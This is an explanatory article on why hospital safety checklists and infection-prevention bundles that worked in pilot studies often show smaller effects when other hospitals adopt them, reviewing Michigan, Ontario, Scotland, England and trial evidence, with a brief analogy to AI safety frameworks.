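# Why safety interventions that work in one organisation fail when rolled out elsewhere

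## Safety programmes and what it means for one to transfer

A safety intervention is a change in tools, procedures or working habits meant to reduce harm. Hospital examples include short checklists that surgical teams read aloud and hygiene steps for inserting tubes into large veins. A safety programme is an intervention together with the training, leadership and measurement that its organisers add. A programme transfers when another organisation adopts it and achieves a comparable reduction in harm. Hospitals have copied each other's programmes on a large scale since the early 2000s, but harm has often not fallen as a result.

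In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) reported that the death rate among surgical patients in eight pilot hospitals worldwide fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after teams began using a 19-item checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) found that the death rate in 101 hospitals went from 0.71% to 0.65% after they adopted such a checklist, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The two starting rates are not directly comparable, because about 60% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, against about 10% in the pilot. One of the eight pilot hospitals was Toronto General, in Ontario, so differences between countries cannot fully explain the different results.

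### What is in a checklist and a bundle

A checklist is a short list of steps that people confirm at set points in a task. The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist has three such points, and the team stops and talks at each one.

| Pause | Who takes part | What they confirm aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia | At least the nurse and the anaesthetist | The patient's identity, the operation, its site and consent; the mark on the site; the check of anaesthetic machine and drugs; a working pulse oximeter (a sensor for blood oxygen); allergies; the risk of a difficult airway or of inhaling stomach contents; the risk of losing more than 500 ml of blood |
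| Before the first cut | Nurse, anaesthetist and surgeon | Everyone's name and role; the patient, operation and site once more; antibiotics within the last 60 minutes; the difficult steps, expected length and blood loss; worries about this patient; sterility and equipment; scans on display |
| Before the patient leaves the room | Nurse, anaesthetist and surgeon | The name of the operation performed; counts of instruments, sponges and needles; specimen labels; equipment faults; the main concerns for recovery |

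In its manual for the list, WHO (2009) advises hospitals to put one person in charge of it, often a nurse, with the authority to hold the team back until it has dealt with each step. Each pause should take no more than a minute. WHO also warns that the list is likely to be "far less effective if used solely as a written instrument". The list is meant to prompt a conversation, and a completed form is only indirect evidence that the conversation took place.

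A bundle is a small set of evidence-based practices that staff should carry out together, every time. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts, developed the idea in 2001 with 13 hospitals that wanted to improve their intensive care. One of its first bundles concerned central lines, which are catheters that end in a large vein near the heart. Bacteria that enter with the line can cause a bloodstream infection, and such infections are often deadly. The bundle has five practices:

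- hand hygiene;
- cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic;
- full barriers during insertion, such as a gown, a mask and large sterile drapes;
- a preferred insertion site, which means avoiding the femoral vein in the groin where possible (some versions name the subclavian vein, under the collarbone, as first choice);
- a daily review of whether the patient still needs the line, and prompt removal if not.

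Doctors already knew these practices when IHI put them together, but the scoring was new. *Using Care Bundles to Improve Health Care Quality* (Resar, Griffin and colleagues, 2012) explains that a patient who gets four of the five practices counts as a failure, unless staff have recorded a medical reason for leaving one out. If staff carry out each step for 90% of patients, and lapses in different steps are independent, only about 59% of patients (0.9⁵) get the whole bundle. To reach IHI's goal of 95% for the bundle, staff would have to carry out each step about 99% of the time. Most clinicians in the first hospitals assumed they were already doing everything in the bundle, but when they measured, some units found that at best 10% to 20% of patients were getting all of it.

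Carol Haraden explains in IHI's *What Is a Bundle?* that randomised trials support every element of a bundle and a named person or team is responsible for it, whereas a checklist can mix essential steps with merely useful ones and may have no clear owner. In practice, hospitals combine the two tools. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) evaluated the most famous project to use the central-line practices, which took place in more than 100 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The units used a checklist to make sure that doctors followed the practices. Staff also stocked a cart with everything needed for an insertion, stopped colleagues who skipped a step (except in emergencies), discussed catheter removal on daily rounds and received regular reports of their own unit's infection numbers.

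A hospital that copies only the checklist from the Michigan programme has adopted a different and much smaller intervention. According to *Human Factors Engineering Contributions to Infection Prevention and Control*, this happened in Spain, where an early effort focused on checklists alone did not reduce line infections, but the full programme later did.

### Four questions behind "it failed"

People who say that a programme failed in a new place may mean that the organisation did not adopt it, that staff did not carry it out, that their practice did not change, or that harm did not fall.

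The middle two are easy to confuse. Suppose a nurse asks before every operation whether the patient has had antibiotics in the last hour, and the anaesthetist answers. The team has carried out that item, but if the anaesthetist was already giving antibiotics on time, practice has not changed and there is no reason to expect the question to reduce infections. Infection-control specialists make a related distinction between process measures, such as the share of patients who get a recommended treatment, and outcome measures, such as the infection rate. Trivedi, Schaffzin and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing strategies to prevent infections in acute-care settings*, recommend collecting both where possible, along with a "balancing" measure for harm the change might cause. For example, a unit that takes patients off ventilators sooner to prevent pneumonia should also count how many of them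 need the breathing tube put back.

The Ontario study answers two of the four questions well. All 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, and deaths did not fall significantly. The only evidence on whether staff carried it out comes from the hospitals themselves, which reported use of 98% or more from the summer of 2010. The province required no formal team training, and Urbach and colleagues say inadequate adherence could explain the result. They worked from administrative records and did not measure antibiotic timing, team briefings or any other practice in the operating room. The null result is therefore useful evidence about the policy as Ontario ran it, but much weaker evidence about what a team gains from using the checklist properly.

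The links also don't always change together. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps at each of the eight pilot hospitals, including airway assessment, antibiotic timing and sponge counts. Across all eight, the share of patients who got all six steps rose from 34% to 57%. At one site the share was 94% both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The benefit may have come from the introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, or from something other than the checklist. At another site the share stayed at zero because hardly any patient had a documented airway assessment, even though timely antibiotics rose from 30% of patients to 96% and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

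A fall in harm does not show that a programme has transferred either. Between 2009 and 2011, a government agency in England ran Matching Michigan, an attempt to repeat the Michigan result in more than 200 intensive care units. Line infections fell by about 60% while it ran, but they fell just as fast in units that were still waiting to join.

### Terms for explaining a difference in results

That English programme illustrates most of the terms used for such cases. For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) spent around 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were taking part in the programme, and interviewed 98 of their staff.

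*Secular trend* is the improvement or decline that would have happened without the programme. An example is the falling infection rate in the English units that had not yet joined. Those units knew they would be joining and may have started early. If so, their figures overstate the trend.

*Headroom* is the preventable harm at a site before the intervention starts. The Michigan units began with a mean of 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day). The first group of English units began at 3.7, so even a perfect copy of the programme had fewer infections to prevent.

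*Context* means everything about the adopting organisation, other than the intervention itself, that can change the intervention's effect. For example, English staff had worked for years under government infection targets that many found harsh, and some saw the new programme as another order from above.

*Fidelity* is the degree to which staff carry out an intervention as its designers intended. Two of the 17 participating units consistently used the checklist while a doctor was inserting the line. Staff in nine units did not realise they were supposed to use it then. Low fidelity to one component need not mean poor care, since hand washing and skin cleaning were good in most of the units, including many that ignored the checklist.

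Two further terms describe changes people make to an intervention or to their behaviour around it, and the two are easily confused.

*Local adaptation* is a deliberate change meant to preserve a programme's effect in a new setting. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, the Michigan teams could choose the order in which they introduced the programme's parts and could reformat its tools. The surgical pilot hospitals translated the checklist where necessary and fitted it to their own workflow. WHO encourages hospitals to adapt the checklist, and they may reorder, reword and add items, but it strongly discourages them from removing a safety step because they cannot manage it under present conditions. A hospital without a working oximeter should consider postponing the operation until it has one, unless life or limb is at stake. Removing the oximeter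 check would adapt the checklist to the hospital's lack of equipment. In the United States, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) offers hospitals a test for modified checklists, *Appendix F. Does Our Checklist Meet the Goals*. Among other things, the hospital checks that its version still has three phases and that staff will read every item aloud instead of relying on memory.

*Adaptive resistance* is a change in behaviour, by the people subject to an intervention, that keeps the intervention's form but weakens its effect. A senior nurse in the English study said that when hospital executives emailed staff demanding missing infection data, staff went back to "just tick boxing" and lost interest in line insertion itself. Staff need not have intended to undermine the intervention. They had limited time and supplied the data the executives were asking for.

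Open refusal is easier to deal with than adaptive resistance. One English consultant had seen nobody wear the recommended hat and mask to insert a line, and told the researchers that he or she would certainly not ask junior doctors to do so. A manager can see such a refusal, argue with it, and sometimes learn from it, since the consultant may be right that the evidence for hats is thin. Adaptive resistance is harder to spot because it leaves the same records as a successful programme. It also does more damage to research, because an evaluator who relies on the completed forms will conclude that staff carried out the intervention and that it did not work, when they had stopped doing the part that mattered.

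The Michigan organisers called their checklist and carts "technical" and their work on attitudes and teamwork "adaptive". "Adaptive" here means culture-changing, which is unrelated to adaptive resistance and different from local adaptation. The main adaptive component was the Comprehensive Unit-based Safety Program, in which staff learn about the science of safety, identify hazards on their own unit and work on them with a senior executive. Trivedi and colleagues note that hospitals that have used it since have had mixed results.

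### The AI terms, and the use of the hospital record

Similar questions arise when safety practices move between organisations that work with artificial intelligence (AI). A *developer* is an organisation that builds an AI model. A *deployer* puts one to use, for example a bank that runs its customer service on a licensed model. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A *safeguard* is a measure that stops an AI system from doing or enabling harm, such as a filter on its output or training to refuse dangerous requests. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy for testing its most capable models and acting on dangerous results.

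The four questions apply here with little change. A developer that publishes a framework modelled on a competitor's has adopted it, but its staff may not run the promised tests, and a bad result may never delay a release. The hardest question to answer is whether anyone is safer as a result.

Hospitals are useful to study here mainly because so many have tried the same programmes. By 2014 almost 6,000 hospitals were using the surgical checklist or had expressed interest in it, according to Urbach and colleagues, whose study covered more than 200,000 operations. Researchers can count deaths and infections the same way at every site, and they have sometimes assigned programmes to hospitals at random. Research on AI safety practices has few of these advantages. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and there are few common measures, like infection rates, for comparing them.

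Good counts did not come automatically in medicine, either. Pronovost and colleagues point out that they could track infections across Michigan because the US Congress had paid for a national surveillance system with standard definitions and hospitals employed infection-control staff to apply them. They wrote in 2006 that nothing similar existed for most other patient safety problems.

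## Before-and-after studies in pilot hospitals and whole regions

Hospitals began copying these programmes because of before-and-after studies. In these studies, researchers count deaths or infections at a group of hospitals, introduce the programme, and count again. The difference between the two counts also includes the effects of anything else that changed in between. Much of the argument about checklists and bundles is about how large those other effects are.

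### Michigan's intensive care units

The Michigan project, known as Keystone ICU, began in October 2003. A team from Johns Hopkins University and the state hospital association invited every Michigan hospital with an adult intensive care unit. Of the 108 units that agreed, 103 supplied usable data, and they held 85% of the state's intensive care beds. Each unit named a doctor and a nurse as team leaders, who joined a coaching call every other week. Infection-control staff from outside the units counted infections every month for up to 18 months after a unit introduced the programme.

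The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days. After adjusting for hospital size and teaching status, Pronovost and colleagues put the final rate at 0.34 times the starting rate (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.50), so the fall was probably between 50% and 77%.

The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months, but these rates are based on small numbers. The typical unit had about 511 catheter-days in its baseline period. At a true rate of 1.4 per 1,000, such a unit would average 0.7 infections over that many days, and about half of such units would have none by chance.

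Forty units had no "before" data because they started the programme immediately, and another eight did not report theirs. Pronovost and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 53 units that had reported continuously from the start and found a larger fall, of 85%, so the missing data probably did not create the result.

The cause of the fall is harder to establish. The units were also introducing a daily goals sheet, a set of measures against pneumonia and the unit-based safety programme. The researchers lacked the resources to watch doctors inserting lines, so they did not know how often staff followed the five practices. They also had no infection figures from units outside the project, although they noted that nobody had reported similarly large falls elsewhere at the time.

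Later work with comparison groups supports a real effect, though not on every measure. Dixon-Woods and colleagues describe an analysis that compared 95 of the Michigan hospitals with 364 others in the surrounding region. Deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan, but deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly.

### The surgical checklist pilot

The eight-hospital pilot was much smaller and faster, running from October 2007 to September 2008 in one to four operating rooms at each hospital. Full-time local data collectors followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. All the patients were at least 16, and none had heart surgery. Between the two periods, the researchers told each lead investigator where their hospital's care was deficient. The local team then spent a week to a month introducing the checklist through lectures, written materials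 and direct guidance.

Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications (including deaths) fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Both changes were statistically significant, and remained so when Haynes and colleagues removed any one hospital from the analysis.

The fall in deaths was uneven, however. In the four hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four in high-income countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily be chance (P = 0.18). Judging by the percentages for each site, those four hospitals had only about 18 deaths before and 11 after, and the death rate rose at one of them. The evidence on complications in the high-income hospitals was stronger, with a fall from 10.3% to 7.1%.

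### Why results like these can be too large

The most familiar problem is a secular trend, a background change in outcomes that is unrelated to the intervention. Haynes and colleagues tried to limit this by finishing within a year, and they checked a large American register of surgical results, which showed no substantial change during 2007. A background trend that nearly halves deaths in a few months would be very unusual, so this is probably not the pilot's main weakness.

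Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually bad (or good) figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. A unit like the typical one in Michigan, with 511 catheter-days a quarter and a true rate of 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, will average 1.4 infections a quarter. In about one quarter in 20, though, it will have four or more by chance. If four infections alarm the managers and they sign up for a safety programme, the next quarter's count will be about two-thirds lower on average, even if the programme does nothing.

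Neither founding study recruited hospitals because they had just had a bad spell. In Michigan the rate also kept falling for 18 months, whereas regression to the mean would have produced most of the drop at once. The problem is worse for reports from single hospitals. *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, a defence of the checklist by Bryce Taylor and three co-authors, published by Longwoods, describes a Canadian head of surgery whose hospitals had four operations on the wrong side of the body in the year before the checklist and none in the year after. Taylor's group had advised him to keep going and consider publishing if the figure stayed at zero. A group of hospitals that averages two such errors a year will have none in about one year in seven, and four or more about as often. If only the surgeons whose numbers stay low write them up, journals will mostly report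 successes. Urbach and colleagues likewise argue that, with thousands of hospitals adopting checklists, many will improve by chance, and those hospitals are more likely to publish.

Volunteer sites cause a different kind of error. Each hospital in the pilot needed a local investigator to lead the project and a supportive administration. In Michigan, every unit's team wanted the programme and wanted to choose when to start. A programme may work in places like these but do much less where nobody asked for it, in which case before-and-after figures that are correct for the volunteers would be a poor forecast for other sites.

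People may also work more carefully because they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). In the pilot, data collectors watched the operation for 37.5% of patients, and adjusting for their presence did not change the findings. That only rules out an effect of having an observer in the room, because all the teams knew that their hospital was taking part in an international study.

### Ontario

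Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report checklist use publicly from July 2010, so they were not volunteers in this sense. All 101 hospitals in the analysis had introduced a checklist by that September, 37 of them in April 2010. Nobody was observing the operating rooms for research. Urbach and colleagues later used administrative records to compare two three-month periods at each hospital, one ending three months before the hospital introduced the checklist and one starting three months after.

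The death rate fell slightly, from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. No hospital had a significant change in deaths, but six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Unplanned returns to the operating room fell from 1.94% of inpatients to 1.78%, while recorded deep vein blood clots and ventilator use rose slightly. A study that tests this many outcomes can be expected to find a few such changes in either direction.

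In the pilot, the death rate afterwards was 0.53 times the rate before (0.8 divided by 1.5), a relative fall of 47%. In Ontario, the odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. When deaths are this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two death rates. The Ontario data are therefore compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, well short of the pilot's 47% fall.

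If the death rate had stayed at 0.71%, the 106,370 operations in the later period would have led to about 755 deaths.

| Effect of the checklist on deaths | Deaths expected in 106,370 operations |
|---|---|
| None | about 755 |
| 20% fall, the largest that Ontario's interval allows | about 605 |
| 47% fall, as in the pilot | about 400 |
| Rate actually recorded in Ontario (0.65%) | about 690 |

The Ontario results rule out an effect as large as the one the pilot reported, but not a smaller one that would still be worthwhile. A 20% fall in deaths would have meant about 150 fewer deaths in three months of surgery, a large benefit from a conversation that takes a few minutes.

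The pilot's figure was imprecise because it rested on only roughly 58 deaths before and 31 after. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a fall of anywhere between 22% and 67%, and the low end of that range is close to the high end of Ontario's. Ontario's result on deaths does not clearly conflict with the result from the pilot's high-income hospitals alone, where the fall in deaths was not significant.

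The pilot and Ontario results do conflict on complications. Complications fell by about 31% in relative terms in the high-income pilot hospitals, while the largest relative fall within Ontario's confidence interval is 10%. Differences in how complications were found may partly explain this. The pilot's trained collectors checked each patient's chart and asked the clinical staff, whereas the Ontario study used administrative data, which Urbach and colleagues accept are a worse way to find complications.

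### The dispute over Ontario

Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, wrote the editorial that accompanied the Ontario results. The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* quotes him as saying that the checklist failed there because "it was not actually used". Almost all the large community hospitals reported compliance of 99% or 100% in the first half of 2013, but a hospital staff member, often a nurse in the operating room, decided whether each checklist counted as complete, and nobody audited the figures. Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief at the institution where Urbach worked, and he and his co-authors recall that colleagues had to keep reminding some surgeons there to take the checklist seriously.

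This is the best objection to the study, and it can't be ruled out with the Ontario data. Observers elsewhere have found that actual use is well below what hospitals record.

Leape also thought an effect was unlikely to appear within three months, but the evidence here favours Urbach and colleagues. They repeated the analysis with longer and shorter periods and got similar results. They also compared hospitals by date of adoption, assuming that early adopters were more enthusiastic, and found that those hospitals did no better. Leape's argument also makes the pilot's result harder to explain, because the pilot's researchers began counting again in the first week of checklist use and still found deaths down by almost half.

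Third, he objected to the mandate, arguing that regulation works best once a practice "of unquestioned value has become the norm", which the checklist had not. Ontario's order did come with less support than the pilot. Still, 97 of the 101 hospitals reported using a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist, though how good these were is unknown.

Taylor and his co-authors worried that Ontario's many low-risk day cases would hide a benefit in sicker patients. The subgroup results give little support to this. The death rate after emergency surgery fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, and the rate among inpatients fell from 1.71% to 1.58%. These are relative falls of about 9% and 8%, nearly the same as for all patients together, and neither was statistically significant.

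The Longwoods article also misinterprets a P value of 0.07, which one version of the Ontario analysis gave for the fall in deaths. The article treats this as 93% confidence that 70 people died because hospitals had not been using the checklist. A P value of 0.07 means that if the checklist had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. It does not give the probability that the checklist works, and it cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of whatever else changed in those months. The odds ratio of 0.91 came from a slightly different model, with a P value of 0.13.

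Later that year Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, answered their critics. They were struck that so many people blamed the hospitals and so few considered that the checklist might be less effective than the pilot suggested. They argued that the items on the list could not together halve deaths, and that earlier estimates had put the preventable share of surgical deaths below half. Many of the items were also already familiar in North America. Accreditation bodies had long required surgeons to mark the site and staff to confirm the patient's identity, and oxygen monitoring had been standard for decades.

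They also described a bias that affects some of the favourable studies. Staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. At one Dutch hospital, patients whose team fully completed the checklist had 77% lower odds of death than patients treated before it was introduced, while those with no completed checklist had 57% higher odds. Sicker patients in the second group probably account for much of the difference. The eight-hospital pilot avoided this bias by counting every eligible patient in the study rooms, whether or not the team had used the checklist properly.

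### Michigan again, in surgery

Keystone Surgery extended the Michigan approach from intensive care to the state's operating rooms, combining a surgical checklist with the same unit-based safety programme. If Keystone ICU had succeeded mainly because of Michigan's hospitals or the general method, Keystone Surgery should have had a good chance of working.

PSNet's *A checklist-based intervention to improve surgical outcomes in Michigan* (2015), a US government summary of an evaluation by Reames, Krell and colleagues, reports that hospitals in the Michigan checklist programme did no better than others on surgical infections or deaths within 30 days. A comparison of 95 participating hospitals with 950 similar ones across the country also suggests that the programme made no difference. It uses claims to Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, for about a million general and vascular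 operations between 2006 and 2011.

That comparison uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change in deaths at the participating hospitals and subtracts the change at the others over the same period. A trend that affects both groups equally cancels out. The relative risk of death was 1.03, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.10, so the data are hard to reconcile with even a 5% fall in deaths. Complications and readmissions did not improve either, and Medicare's average payment for the original hospital stay rose by $516.

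According to PSNet's summary, one reason is that many of the surgical sites lacked the means to collect performance data and report them regularly to frontline staff. In the intensive care project, teams had received their infection counts every month. The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by supplying performance data to some surgical sites and not others.

### Michigan again, in England

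Matching Michigan aimed to cut line infections in English intensive care units to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days or lower, the rate that Michigan had reached. Units joined in four groups, one after another. The order was not random, but units still waiting could serve as a comparison for those that had started.

Of England's 223 units, 215 sent in some infection data. In adult units, the infection rate was 3.7 in the first group's opening quarter and 1.48 across all groups by the last quarter of 2010. A simple before-and-after study would have compared only these two rates and found a 60% reduction.

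The staggered start made that interpretation hard to defend. Each new group of adult units joined with an infection rate close to the previous group's rate after training, and the decline did not speed up after any group's training. Infections that patients picked up before entering intensive care, which the programme did not target, were also falling. Across the country, bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 22% over the same two years. In children's units the rate fell from 5.65 to 2.89, but there were too few infections to tell whether that was more than chance.

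The programme may still have helped the waiting units, since its materials were on a public website from the beginning. It may also have helped some units more than others, since staff responded to it very differently. But England had already been campaigning against hospital infections for years, and the programme's contribution can't be separated from the effect of those campaigns.

The comparison also casts some doubt on the Michigan result. Keystone ICU had no waiting group, so a trend like England's could have gone unnoticed in its main analysis. The later controlled studies make it unlikely that a background trend explains all of Michigan's 66% fall, though it probably explains some of it.

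### How much room there was to improve

England's lower starting rate accounts for part of the difference from Michigan. The two ended at almost the same level, so the rate in English units had to fall much less to get there.

| | Michigan | England, adult units |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate per 1,000 catheter-days | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Final rate | 1.4 | 1.48 |
| Fall | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Relative fall | 82% | 60% |
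| Fewer infections a year in a unit with 2,000 catheter-days | about 13 | about 4 |

Michigan's relative fall is larger here than the 66% from the statistical model because these are unadjusted means. Even if the programme had caused all of the improvement in both places, an English unit would have prevented about a third as many infections as a Michigan unit for the same effort.

However, the mean of 7.7 overstates how much most Michigan units could improve. Among units with baseline data, the median rate was 2.7 and three-quarters had rates of 4.8 or lower, so a minority with very high rates must have pulled up the mean. Much of the avoidable harm was probably in that minority. A hospital estimating what it would gain from copying Michigan should use its own rate rather than the state's average.

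The Michigan hospitals also had room to improve their supplies. When the project began, only 19% of them included chlorhexidine in the kits their intensive care units used for inserting lines. The organisers wrote to the chief executives, and six weeks later 64% were stocking it in the units' line carts. In England, many hospitals had switched to chlorhexidine before Matching Michigan started, and the health department had been promoting much the same practices since 2007.

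The two starting rates may not be fully comparable, because a unit finds only the infections it tests for. In Michigan, infection-control staff from outside the units reported the infections, while English units could choose how to collect their data. When the English organisers checked 17 units, they found that the number of blood cultures ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days. Michigan probably started from a worse position, because the gap between 7.7 and 3.7 is large, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

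### South Carolina's volunteers

The most encouraging American result for the surgical checklist came from South Carolina. According to the Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, the state hospital association and two Harvard-linked groups invited every hospital in the state to join a voluntary programme with twelve steps. Fourteen hospitals had completed it by December 2013.

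*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares those 14 hospitals with 44 others in the state. In the hospitals that completed the programme, deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. In the other 44, they rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. The difference-in-differences estimate was a 22% reduction, which is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.002). Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends before the programme began, which is the main check on whether such a comparison is fair.

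The comparison is weak because the analysis divided hospitals by whether they had completed the programme. AJMC's *South Carolina Hospitals Saw Surgery Deaths Drop After Implementing WHO Checklist* incorrectly describes the comparison hospitals as ones that did not take part. A hospital that can finish twelve steps over several years probably has stable management and staff who care about safety, and it may well have been improving in other ways during the same years. A hospital in turmoil would drop out or never start, and so would be counted in the comparison group. Similar trends before 2010 cannot rule this out, because a new chief of surgery in 2011 might introduce both the checklist and other improvements.

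About a quarter of the 22% also comes from the rise in deaths at the other hospitals, which could itself be due to chance. And the figure is for hospitals that finished the programme, so it doesn't measure what a state gains by offering it. If all 58 hospitals had treated the same number of patients, the state's overall death rate would have been about 3.5% in both years. The hospitals surely differed in size, so this is only an illustration, but it matters to a health official comparing South Carolina with Ontario, because Ontario's figure includes the reluctant hospitals.

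### Scotland's national programme

Scotland introduced the checklist everywhere between 2008 and 2010, as part of a national patient safety programme. Both Scotland and Ontario made the checklist compulsory, but only Scotland gave hospitals regional support, training for theatre staff and national meetings twice a year. Operating theatres displayed charts of how often their teams used the checklist, so that staff could compare themselves with neighbouring theatres.

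Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, analysed 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation between 2000 and 2014. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the years before a change and checks whether later results depart from it. The rate of death in hospital after surgery was almost flat up to 2007. It then fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year during the three years of the rollout, and by about 0.02 points a year afterwards. By 2014 the rate was 0.46%, which was 37% lower (interval 18% to 55%) than the 0.72% expected if the old trend had continued.

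The death rate among patients who had no operation did not improve over the same period, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is a poor explanation. Returns to theatre after planned operations had also been rising slightly before the rollout, and began to fall once it started.

The comparison can't exclude some other change that affected only surgical patients, such as better anaesthesia or a shift towards safer operations. The projection also extends a flat trend seven years beyond 2007. Ramsay and colleagues had only summary figures, so they could not adjust for each patient's illness, and they did not assess how well teams carried out the checklist. The surgical part of the national programme also aimed to reduce wound infections and blood clots, although the checklist was its main new element. Several of the researchers had worked on the original pilot, and another was the Scottish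 government's clinical director for healthcare quality. Their involvement is less of a concern than it might be, because recording deaths in a national register requires little judgement.

Scotland and Ontario had similar early results. In Ontario, the death rate fell by 0.06 percentage points between two periods whose midpoints were nine months apart. Scotland's death rate would have fallen by about 0.05 points in nine months at the pace seen during its rollout. Ramsay and colleagues had years of further data to check whether the decline lasted, whereas Urbach and colleagues stopped after one short period and could not tell their small fall from chance. The two studies count deaths differently and include different patients, so the match may be a coincidence, but Ontario is weaker evidence against the Scottish result than the seemingly opposite headline findings suggest.

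### The surgical results side by side

| Programme | Compared with | Change in deaths | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hospital pilot | Same operating rooms, months earlier | 47% fall | 22% to 67% fall (rough estimate) |
| Ontario | Same hospitals, nine months earlier | 9% fall | 20% fall to 3% rise |
| Keystone Surgery | 950 similar hospitals | 3% rise | 3% fall to 10% rise |
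| South Carolina | 44 hospitals that had not completed the programme | 22% fall | Chance unlikely (P = 0.002) |
| Scotland | Its own earlier trend, continued to 2014 | 37% fall | 18% to 55% fall |

Ramsay and colleagues think the checklist works best when a wider, collaborative safety effort supports it. That fits the results in Scotland and South Carolina, and in Ontario, where hospitals had little such support. Keystone Surgery fits less well, because its hospitals had a programme for changing safety culture as well as a checklist, and their patients did no better. A possible explanation is that many of those hospitals lacked regular feedback on their results. That may be right, but the five programmes differed in so many ways that one can always find a difference that fits.

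## Randomised trials of checklists and training programmes

Before-and-after studies don't show how much of an improvement would have happened without the programme. Randomised trials estimate this by randomly selecting which organisations get the programme, or when they get it, and comparing them with organisations that have not received it.

### How random assignment removes the trend

Researchers testing a checklist usually randomise whole hospitals, wards or specialties, which they call clusters. Randomising individual patients, as most drug trials do, rarely works because a surgical team that has learned to pause and talk before an operation is likely to do the same for patients in the control group. Changes over time from other causes, such as a national infection campaign, affect both the intervention and control clusters, so they cancel out when researchers compare the two groups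 over the same dates.

Randomising whole hospitals or clinics instead of individual patients makes a trial's results less precise. Patients at one hospital share its staff and equipment, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and each further patient adds less information. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 1,300 births per clinic and a ρ of only 0.01, the divisor is about 14, so 157,000 births provide about as much information as 11,000 unrelated ones. These figures are roughly those of the Indian childbirth trial discussed below, where pairing similar clinics recovered some of the lost precision.

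In a stepped-wedge trial, groups start the programme one after another, in random order, until all have it. The design suits programmes that organisers think are too valuable to withhold from anyone. Matching Michigan had a similar schedule, but the order was not random.

The design can make an ineffective programme appear to work if infections are falling everywhere, for example by one per 1,000 catheter-days each quarter.

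| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to start | 10 | 9 (started) | 8 (started) | 7 (started) |
| Second to start | 10 | 9 | 8 (started) | 7 (started) |
| Third to start | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 (started) |

The six results without the programme average 9.3 and the six with it average 7.7, so a useless programme seems to prevent 18% of infections. But within any one quarter, the groups that have started the programme do no better than those still waiting. An analysis that adjusts for the date will correctly show no effect. Without that adjustment, a stepped-wedge trial is no better protected against a trend than a before-and-after study.

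### The Michigan infection programme in other hospitals

The Michigan programme to reduce line infections did well in a randomised trial. Marsteller, Sexton and Hsu (2012), in *A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line–associated bloodstream infections*, tested it in 45 intensive care units at 35 hospitals in two Adventist healthcare systems. As in Michigan, the units combined the line-insertion practices with the unit-based safety programme. One group of hospitals started in March 2007 and the other in October.

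In the early group, infections fell from 4.48 per 1,000 catheter-days in 2006 to 1.33 in the last quarter of 2007. In the later group, which was only just starting the programme by then, they fell from 2.71 to 2.16. The early group's final rate was 0.30 times its starting rate and the later group's was 0.80 times. The ratio of the two is 0.37, a fall of 63% beyond the trend. In the adjusted analysis, the fall was 81%, with a confidence interval of 43% to 94%. The later group's rate also dropped below 1 per 1,000 within a year of getting the programme.

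The early group happened to start with a higher rate, so regression to the mean probably exaggerated its improvement. But even the bottom of the interval is a large effect, and the later group's 20% fall gives some idea of the trend that the original Michigan study could not measure. The trial is good evidence that the programme can work outside Michigan, at least in American hospitals whose parent organisations want it.

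### Norway's trial of the surgical checklist

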